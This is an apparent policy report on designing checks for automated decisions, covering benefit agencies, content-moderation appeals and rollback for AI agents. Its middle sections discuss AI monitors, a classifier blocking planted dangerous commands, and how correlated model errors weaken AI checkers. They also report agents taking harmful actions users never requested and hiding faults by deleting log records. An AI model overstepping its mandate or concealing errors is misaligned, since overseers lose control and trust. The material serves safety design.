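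A simple random sample of 400 files would have turned up about 13 errors instead of 34. It would also have given a slightly more precise estimate of the total number of errors, because here each error found in the larger group adds 45 to the estimate. Heavier sampling of risky groups is therefore mainly useful for finding more errors to repair or learning about a small group. SSA's random sample of hearing decisions included at least 350 from each region for a similar reason. If one decision in five needs further review, a sample of 350 gives that share to within about four percentage points.

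Published figures do not always make the weighting clear. Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* summarises a 2026 audit of people whom SSA had considered penalising. The auditors divided these people into groups, drew 225 of them at random and found errors in 168 cases, or 75%. This sample error rate describes everyone referred for a penalty only if the auditors sampled each group at the same rate or weighted the results.

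Weighting also requires every decision to have a known chance of selection. If a model decides which files to read and gives some no chance, reviewers learn nothing about those files from the results. SSA uses model-guided reviews to find errors and separate quality assurance reviews to measure accuracy. A smaller organisation could do both with one budget by setting aside part of its reading time for a purely random sample.

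### What a pattern can reveal

SSA's judges are a good test of pattern alarms because their approval rates vary widely. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covered 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023. On average they approved 57% of claims, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. The inspector general examined the 24 judges at the extremes and concluded that an extreme rate does not by itself indicate error. For most of these judges, the Appeals Council had agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed.

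That conclusion is right but less reassuring than it sounds. For some judges the Council had reviewed only a handful of decisions, in one case two. And because the Council's test is whether substantial evidence supports a decision, two judges could decide the same file in opposite ways and both pass. In one office, one judge approved 91% of claims and another 21%. SSA assigns cases in rotation, so differences between claimants probably explain little of that gap. An alarm can reveal this kind of inconsistency, but somebody has to read files to learn which judge is making mistakes.

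Outliers may still be a good place to look. In an older study, the SSA Office of the Inspector General sampled 275 approvals by 44 outlying judges and estimated that 38 (14%) would have ended in denial or dismissal if SSA had reviewed them before payment. In the random sample from 2011, the figure was about 5%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the outlying judges' approvals contained more errors, even though most would have stood.

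SSA may not choose cases for own-motion review by judge or office, because the law protects judges' independence. It can examine individual judges only after payment, in the focused reviews described in the manual page *Quality Assurance Reviews* (2015). Software has no such independence to protect, so an organisation should compare results by model version, supplier and server, and read extra files from any that stands out.

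Surges of complaints are harder to use, since few people complain. Suppose an agency averages 20 complaints a week about stopped payments. A new fault wrongly stops 300 payments, and 2% of those claimants complain, adding six complaints. The weekly total often varies by four or five anyway, so an alarm set at 34, about three standard deviations above the average, would go off less than one time in ten. But if the agency sorts complaints by reason code, and the relevant code normally gets one complaint a week, an alarm set at six would go off about seven times in ten. With 100 such codes, there would be about three false alarms a year.

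A fault that has existed since launch causes no surge, because the usual range already includes its effects. The agency can look for such faults by comparing the software's results with those of the staff it replaced. If the software stops twice as many payments, the agency should review a sample of the extra cases before assuming that the staff were too lenient.

### Matching triggers to errors

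Severe errors that a program can recognise need an automatic rule. If software is about to end a household's only income without contacting the household, reviewing a 1% sample of cases would miss 99 in 100 such households and help the other one only if the review came in time. A rule can check every case with little extra work, though each new rule adds false alarms.

Random samples are useful for finding common errors that nobody has described yet. If software counts a month's wages twice in 3% of cases, a random sample of 300 files should contain about nine examples, enough for a reviewer to notice the cause. The agency can then write a rule to detect the error and search past decisions for it.

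Pattern alarms suit systematic errors, especially new ones. If bans for one type of violation triple overnight after a platform updates its moderation model, the platform should pause those bans and review some of them, even if nobody has complained.

Complaints are essential when only the affected person knows the decisive fact, such as that the wages in the file belong to a neighbour with the same name. The notice should therefore list the facts behind the decision in enough detail for the person to check them, including, for example, the employer's name and the dates of work.

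An organisation with little money should still review a small random sample of decisions, because this shows how well the other triggers work. When reviewers find a bad decision that nobody contested, they can ask the person affected whether the notice arrived and why they didn't complain. If most of these people never saw a notice, the organisation should fix its notices before it hires more appeals staff.

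## Choosing who or what does the checking

Once a trigger has picked out a decision, somebody or something has to examine it. The table compares four possible checkers.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost | Independence | Access to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected user | Knows facts missing from the file, but soon stops reading routine requests | The user's time and attention | Independent of the organisation, but has a stake in the result | Usually only a notice or a prompt |
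| Trained employee | Varies with training, and falls sharply when a wrong AI answer is already on the screen | Minutes to an hour of paid time per case | Weak, because the employer also made the decision | Full, if the employer allows it |
| Second AI model | Steady over long sessions, but may repeat the first model's mistakes | Very low | Often weak, even if another company built it | Whatever the designer supplies |
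| Outside body | Often disagrees with the organisation when it can see the evidence | A fee for the organisation and weeks of waiting for the user | Strong | Only what the organisation hands over |

### The planted command

When a coding agent asks permission before each action, its user does the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing people in this role with auto mode's classifier, a second model that blocks risky actions the user has not authorised.

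A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command could do no damage.

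The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same set. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

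If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 with the classifier alone. Adding the person would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

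The true figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and someone who might lose a real database has more reason to read the prompt and knows better which folders matter. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The commands were also clearly dangerous. An action that is harmful only because the user meant something else is harder to recognise, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of real cases of overreach. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

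Data from real projects show the same pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

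### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting a task. This suggests that people pay more attention to one question about the whole task than to repeated questions about single actions.

However, the two rates measure different things. A user may reject a plan because another approach would be neater, without noticing any danger. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans, so 39% is not a detection rate. To find out how many dangerous steps people notice, a designer could repeat the August experiment using plans with such steps planted in them.

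Even so, asking the user to approve a plan is probably better than asking about each action. If a task takes 60 actions, a user prompted for each one answers 60 questions, and by the last ten is in the range where testers caught about one dangerous command in 20. A plan needs only one answer, which the user gives while still fresh. The classifier can then compare each action with the approved plan, which serves as a written mandate, and refer only the exceptions to the user.

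A question that combines several approvals should cover the steps of one decision, not decisions about different people. A benefits officer who approves 40 payment stops with one click answers fewer questions, but is less likely to notice that one of the claimants has somebody else's wages on file.

A designer should also compare a new check with the checking people do now, which may be very little. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

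### Automation bias

Trained reviewers have a related weakness, automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a chatbot's suggestions on caseworkers. The 125 participants came from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, where caseworkers help people apply for benefits, including SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggestion from the chatbot beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

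The clearest comparison covers 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The control group answered 38% of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, which most of the control group got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost zero. They also spent about as long on each question as the control group, so the suggestions evidently did not prompt them to check more.

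Caseworkers also rejected correct advice. Those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore lead them to reject more good advice along with the bad.

These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims, and no real client depended on their answers. More than a third failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the analysis because caseworkers are often distracted in their real work too. An agency's own reviewers, who work with one programme every day, may do better.

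Experience seems to help, but not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. General training about AI doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received suggestions with planted errors still scored significantly worse on diagnostic reasoning.

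The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own job. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the task. This is probably the best reason to expect programmers to do better on their own projects than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

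How the organisation sets up the review also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can approve a payment stop with one click but must write a page to annul it, the form favours approval. It would be fairer to require the same short entry for both, such as the line of the record that supports the conclusion.

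Reviewers could also answer the question themselves before they see the software's decision. An officer would first look at the wage record and the claimant's file, note whether they belong to the same person, and only then open the software's match. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and participants from the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. The task was very different from a benefits review, but these rates are low enough to make the method worth trying.

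An employee's loyalty to the company can also bias their review. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes a study of human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers should therefore report to somebody outside the team that runs the system and have written rules on when to overrule it. An organisation can easily comply on paper with legal duties to involve a human without giving reviewers either safeguard.

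### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is cheap to run and doesn't tire, but it may be wrong about the same cases as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

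Newer models also tend to make errors together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

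To see what this does to a pair of checks, let *p* be the miss rate of each and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The share of bad decisions that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two checks each miss 10% of bad decisions and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. The table shows how many of 1,000 bad decisions get past both checks at the correlations Hossain and colleagues measured.

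| Pair of checks, each missing 10% | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 16 |
| Two judges built from small open-weight models | 0.21 | 29 |
| Leading models from three companies, taken in pairs | 0.56 | 60 |
| The same model twice, with identical errors | 1 | 100 |

If two leading models did the checking, the second would catch about 40 of every 100 bad decisions that the first had missed. A designer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect it to catch 90.

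The same calculation applies when the first model is the decision-maker. Suppose it gets 10% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a checker with the same error rate decides every case again. At a correlation of 0.56, the checker would be right on 90% of all decisions but would miss 60% of the first model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used models as judges. The models marked wrong answers as correct if they had made the same mistake themselves.

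A weaker but less similar model can be the better second check. The small open-weight models were right only about 66% of the time, so a 10% miss rate is too low for them. But if the second check misses 34% and the correlation is 0.07, the pair misses about 44 in 1,000, fewer than a pair of leading models would. A model this inaccurate would also object to about a third of sound decisions, so its objections should send a case to a better checker rather than stop the decision.

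#### Adding more models

A panel of models has similar limits. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry roughly as much information as this number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people. Panels of people were about twice as independent as the models, though people shared errors too.

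*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the majority often outvoted it. An organisation could instead refer a case whenever any model objects, which would catch more errors but produce many more false alarms.

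*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap. It tested three leading models on checking whether agents had met listed requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two checks that each miss 10% would together miss about 3%. That is half the figure for the leading models in the table, but three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation evidently depends on the task, so a designer has to measure it on the organisation's own decisions.

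Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this with a small set of examples whose correct answers are known. For a narrow check, the organisation can run both checkers on the same test cases with planted errors and count how many of the errors both miss.

Rewording the question is unlikely to make a second model more independent of the first. Kohli tried different wordings and settings with almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. A different type of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically to make judgements shared many errors with general language models.

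Ordinary code is a more promising second check when the question is simple enough. A program that compares two claimant numbers can't misread a sentence the way a language model might. But if the wage file names the wrong person, two models, a program and a careful officer may all confirm the payment stop because they read the same false record.

### Europe's out-of-court bodies

An outside body has no reason to protect the original decision. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can take a moderation dispute to a certified independent body, generally for free, and the platform pays. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases, according to the European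 Commission.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives newer figures from one of these bodies, which covers six platforms. It handles a dispute in five steps:

1. The user submits the dispute online.
2. The Centre checks that the dispute is within its scope.
3. It asks the platform for the content at issue.
4. If it can see the content, its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account.
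5. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour.

The scope excludes hacked accounts and the policy on child sexual abuse material, so many of the people who told the Oversight Board about wrongful bans would have no remedy here.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received 12,400 eligible disputes and made 10,285 decisions. It upheld the platform in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714 after seeing the content, a reversal rate of 59%. The other 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total, were defaults. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was right.

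The same caution applies to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Where platforms should have supplied restricted content, 66% of its decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. Platforms lost 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in presenting the system as useful, but they also publish its failures.

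### Decisions made without the evidence

How often Appeals Centre Europe could review a case depended heavily on who held the content.

| Dispute | Who holds the content | Cases | Content reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post stayed up after a complaint | Anyone with the link | More than 3,200 decisions | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed a post | The platform | Nearly 1,800 decisions | Nearly 600 | 52% |
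| The platform suspended an account | The platform | More than 5,000 eligible disputes | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can use the user's link to review a post that is still online. For a suspended account, it needs the platform to send the last item that broke the rules, which happened in fewer than 3% of cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile description. Although the Centre had the same reviewers throughout, it could review almost no suspensions, which are the most serious penalty.

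The 35% reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other suspensions were wrong. Platforms may have sent the content mainly when it supported their decision, and some users who won by default may have deserved to be suspended.

A default decision should give the platform a reason to produce the evidence, but only if losing has a consequence. The Centre's decisions take 65 days on average and do not restore an account by themselves. The Centre rarely learns whether platforms comply. Of more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms.

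An organisation that sets up its own outside checker can avoid this with a binding rule that a decision lapses if the organisation doesn't supply the file by the deadline. For a dangerous account, the checker could allow one short extension while the suspension continues, if a named employee explains the delay. Without these limits, the organisation could keep any ban in place by failing to find the evidence for it.

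Giving the checker direct access would be better still, because nobody would have to ask for the file. More context can also improve an AI checker. In a test with the safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened its classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On new attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

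Even an accurate, independent checker cannot check a decision without the record. Before appointing a checker, the organisation should test the candidate on 20 past decisions, giving it exactly the material it would receive in practice. If the candidate can't answer the question for each ground from that material, the organisation needs to widen the candidate's access before spending money on better reviewers or a better model.

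## Timing the check and repairing the harm

The harder a decision's effects are to reverse, the earlier the check should run. A platform can hide a post and restore it a day later with little lasting damage, but a ruling that an agent should have kept a file is of little use once the file can't be recovered. An organisation can check a decision before it takes effect, undo the effect afterwards, or set the decision aside and make a new one.

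Checking first has a cost, because sound decisions have to wait too. As before, *b* is the share of decisions that are bad and *q* the share of the harm that a repair would undo. Let *h* be the harm a bad decision does if it takes effect, and *D* the cost of delaying a sound one. If the check would find the same errors at either time, it should run first when

*b*(1 − *q*)*h* > (1 − *b*)*D*

The designer should estimate *q* from the affected person's position. An agency can repay a stopped benefit in full and record the case as fully corrected, but the parent may still have paid a bank charge for a missed bill and spent days collecting documents.

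### HMRC's Child Benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC began looking for them by matching its records against Home Office travel data. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to open enquiries and suspend payments. The staff relied on computer matches, though, so the case is still a good test of when to check.

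HMRC knew the travel data could not prove that anybody had left. The data recorded plans to travel, so a cancelled holiday could look like a departure. It also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked first for payroll records showing continued work in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches, and HMRC kept paying those people. It suspended payments to another 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence.

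HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the national rollout in August 2025 as well, but they were not available in time. It considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so officials at a working-level meeting moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension, and nobody formally assessed the risk. The Home Office's matching also covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

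By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments on 23,794 claims. As calls and press reports mounted, it stopped opening new enquiries and ran a simpler payroll check on the open ones. The table shows the outcomes as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
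| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's payroll figure is 13% here because the table leaves out matches that HMRC removed for other reasons, such as a claimant's death.

After the problems emerged, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It thinks this explains the fall from 54% to 38%, so the fall does not prove that the rollout selected worse cases. The telephone checks may have let some people who had moved abroad keep their benefit.

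If HMRC had run the payroll check first, 5,327 families would have kept their payments uninterrupted, but HMRC would still have suspended 8,829 eligible claimants. The pilot had also suspended eligible people (39% of those suspended), but HMRC took the other 61% as support for suspending payments at once. HMRC also argued that a suspension would prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls, but a letter with a deadline might have prompted many of them without stopping anyone's money.

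Since March 2026, HMRC has run the payroll check first and given claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends a payment. The month's notice is probably the more important change for people HMRC cannot clear using payroll records, such as the self-employed.

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed under the new process were ineligible. The payroll check alone could explain this improvement, because removing the 5,327 cleared claims from the first rollout would have left 18,467, of which 49% were ineligible. But the first cases to close may not be typical. In the first rollout, only 8% of cases closed by November were ineligible.

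### The 17,048 restored payments

In January 2026, Marks gave MPs figures that made the rollout look much worse. By the end of December, HMRC had reinstated payments for 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or about 71% (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). It had found only 1,109 claimants non-compliant, and another 5,600 had not replied.

Those figures included cases that staff had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of HMRC's later correction in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In Marks's revised table, the number confirmed as eligible by December is 12,800, about 4,200 lower than the earlier figure.

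The January figures also came early in the process. HMRC still had 10,000 enquiries open in December, and it ends payments to people who do not reply. Its count of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February. By late July it had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and 9,300 (39%) as ineligible.

Many of those 9,300 findings are therefore probably based on the family's silence rather than evidence that it had moved. Most may still be right, since a family that loses its benefit has good reason to call. But the number of ineligible claimants fell by about 300 between March and July, as some people asked HMRC to reconsider. An agency should report findings based on silence separately from those based on evidence.

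### The price of waiting

HMRC's figures allow a rough test of the formula. In 2026–27, Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child. Giving an ineligible family a month's notice therefore costs about £117 if the family has one child and £195 if it has two. About 61% of the suspensions in the first rollout fell on eligible families. At that error rate, notice is worth its cost if the harm from a wrongful suspension that arrears do not repair is more than about £75 for a family with one child, or £125 for a family with two.

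Giving all 9,300 ineligible families a month's notice would have cost about £1.1 million to £1.8 million, or 2–3% of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved through the first rollout. HMRC could have tried to recover some of that cost.

Notice would be harder to justify on cost alone if mistakes were rare. With only 5% of suspensions wrong, the unrepaired harm from each wrongful suspension would have to average more than about £2,200 to £3,700 for notice to be worth its cost. A family that loses its home would suffer far more harm than that, so an agency should not rely on an average when the benefit is most of a household's income.

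Delay can be much more dangerous in content moderation. A threat that stays online for a day may reach its target, while a platform can usually restore a post it removed by mistake. If 10% of removals are wrong and restoring a post undoes 80% of the harm, removing first is better whenever leaving a harmful post up during the check would do more than about 2% as much harm as a wrongful removal. But *q* can fall quickly. A post about tomorrow's protest is worth little to its author if the platform restores it next week, so the platform still needs to check within hours.

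An organisation can often avoid the choice by taking a milder action first. It can hide a post instead of deleting it, freeze a transfer instead of returning it, or move a folder to a recycle bin for 30 days. Each gives a reviewer time to check the decision before its effect becomes permanent.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary apps, sorts actions by whether the agent can undo them completely, offset them with another action (a compensating action), or do neither. Cancelling a hotel booking, for example, is a compensating action because it releases the room but may leave the user with a fee.

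| Class | Example | What remains after repair | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Nothing | Afterwards, while the copy exists and nobody has relied on the edit |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel room that the user can cancel for a fee | The fee | Before, if the fee would matter to the user |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer, or deleting the only copy of a file | The whole effect | Before |

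An action can move down this table as time passes, which is one reason stock exchanges rule so quickly on erroneous trades. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

1. Somebody has a full record of that state.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can restore the state without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

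If an agent cuts a shop's price from £40 to £4, the shop can meet the first two conditions by changing the price back. But it can't meet the third once a customer has seen the £4 price, even if nobody has bought anything.

Waghmare and Sufi also gave 536 agent tools draft ratings on a five-level scale of how hard their actions are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes reading a file, and 115 of the remaining 203 in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. Other people might well rate the same tools differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with the help of an AI model, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a harder-to-reverse class. A designer should therefore test an undo procedure before relying on a label.

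Restoring a saved copy can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, it brought back the original file but erased work that someone else added after the agent's edit. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. An undo procedure should at least check whether the file has changed since the agent edited it and, if it has, ask a person how to proceed.

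Designers get little help from existing tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The standard has a label for destructive tools, but none for naming a compensating action or a way to check whether an action took effect. Research has also neglected the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

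*CoAgent* (2026) requires developers to write each tool in three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second performs the action, and the third restores the earlier state. The saving has to come first because a command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to rebuild it. Payments and external emails have no third part, so the system holds them back until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

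### Rolling back from a log

Many recovery systems depend on a transaction log, which lists each action with its inputs and result. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a system that uses one as follows:

1. Before each action, it records the action as pending. Afterwards it adds the result or the failure.
2. If an action fails, it tries again when the fault looks temporary, and then looks for another way to achieve the same thing.
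3. If neither works, it goes back through the log, starting with the latest completed action, because later actions may depend on earlier ones.
4. For each action it finds the paired compensating action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes the details it needs from the log, such as the confirmation number.
5. It gives the agent a summary of what it has undone.

In a simulated airline service, an agent using RAC succeeded in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the same kind of agent without it. A task also counted as a success if the agent handed it to a person and left no unwanted effects.

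In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The ordinary agent failed in all three attempts, while RAC succeeded in two of three. With a more advanced model, RAC failed in all three. These are very few runs, but they show that a designer cannot assume a rollback will work.

RAC also has a dangerous default. If it finds no compensating action, it treats the original action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default so that harmless actions, such as printing text, would not cause errors. But an email cannot be unsent, so RAC would find no compensating action and treat sending it as harmless too.

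*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes irreversible actions safer by holding them until they get explicit clearance, such as a person's approval. It delays changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, until all earlier work on the same resource has finished. It runs other external actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails. If a compensating action also fails, the system retries it up to three times and then leaves it for a person.

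Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on tasks that each included two emails, with artificial faults in some of the runs. Atomix let none of the 1,200 emails out prematurely. A system that restored a saved state and tried again sent 1,351 emails, which was worse than the 1,200 sent with no recovery system, because restoring the state did not recall emails already sent and the retries produced duplicates.

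### A payment and an email

The following example combines several of these failures. A company's agent has to pay a supplier's £900 invoice and then email the supplier to ask for the goods. The payment service allows cancellations for an hour. It takes the payment, but its reply gets lost. The agent receives no answer, so it pays again and sends the email. A checker then notices the second payment and orders a rollback.

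A simple rollback starts with the email, skips it because it can't be unsent, and then cancels both payments. The supplier has read the email and ships the goods, but the company has now paid nothing.

The problem started when the agent guessed what the missing reply meant. Trofimov and Novikov describe three ways an agent can make this guess, and each can go wrong.

| Agent's response | If the first payment went through | If it did not |
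|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The company pays twice | The company pays once, as intended |
| Assume success and send the email | The supplier ships paid goods, as intended | The supplier ships unpaid goods |
| Request a refund | The company gets its money back but still owes the invoice | The company may receive a refund for a payment it never made |

The agent should first check with the payment service whether the payment went through. If the service can't confirm this but detects repeated reference numbers, the agent can safely try again with the same number. Otherwise it should stop and ask a person. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) likewise requires a bank to establish whether a payment took effect before retrying. It also treats a compensating payment as a separate operation that needs its own authority, so an instruction to pay £900 does not by itself authorise the agent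 to take the money back.

Once the agent has paid twice, it should cancel only the duplicate. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that rejects a compensating action if later steps still depend on what it would reverse. That rule would stop the agent from cancelling both payments if the log records that the supplier's shipment depends on one of them.

Mnemosyne also adds each compensating action to the log as a new entry and never deletes the old one. It rejects any repair that would remove the evidence of the fault without fixing it. Without this rule, an agent could appear to solve the problem by deleting its record of the second payment, and an auditor would find only one payment.

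The simplest protection is to put the irreversible step last. The agent should compare the invoice with its mandate, pay under one reference number, wait for confirmation and only then send the email.

This order can't prevent every loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) discusses a user who loses a deposit when an agent correctly refuses to continue a task. Nothing the agent does can return the money, so the user has to decide what to do next. The agent should stop, list what it has done and what it cannot undo, and set out the remaining options. An "undo" button that restored everything except the deposit would mislead the user unless it made that exception clear.

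### Deciding again

Annulling a decision about a person often leaves the original question open. If a checker annuls a decision to stop a claimant's payment because the claimant had no notice, someone still has to decide whether the claimant earned too much. Who should do that depends on what was wrong with the first decision.

| Ground for annulment | What happens next | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
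| Excess of mandate | The earlier position returns, and the case ends unless somebody has the power to decide it | An official with that power |
| Intolerable outcome | The organisation looks for a result that is not on the list | A senior person outside the team that runs the system |
| No notice or hearing | The person receives notice and has time to reply | An officer who took no part in the first decision |
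| No reasons, or reasons that do not fit | Somebody decides from the file and writes new reasons | An officer who has not read the old reasons |
| Compromised decision-maker | The approved system processes clean inputs | The approved system, with an officer reviewing any adverse result |

Like any other reviewer, the new decision-maker should form a view before seeing the earlier result. The organisation also needs a deadline for the new decision, such as 30 days, and if it misses the deadline, the person keeps the payment or the account. Without a deadline, a claimant who wins an annulment could wait longer for an answer than one who lost and appealed.

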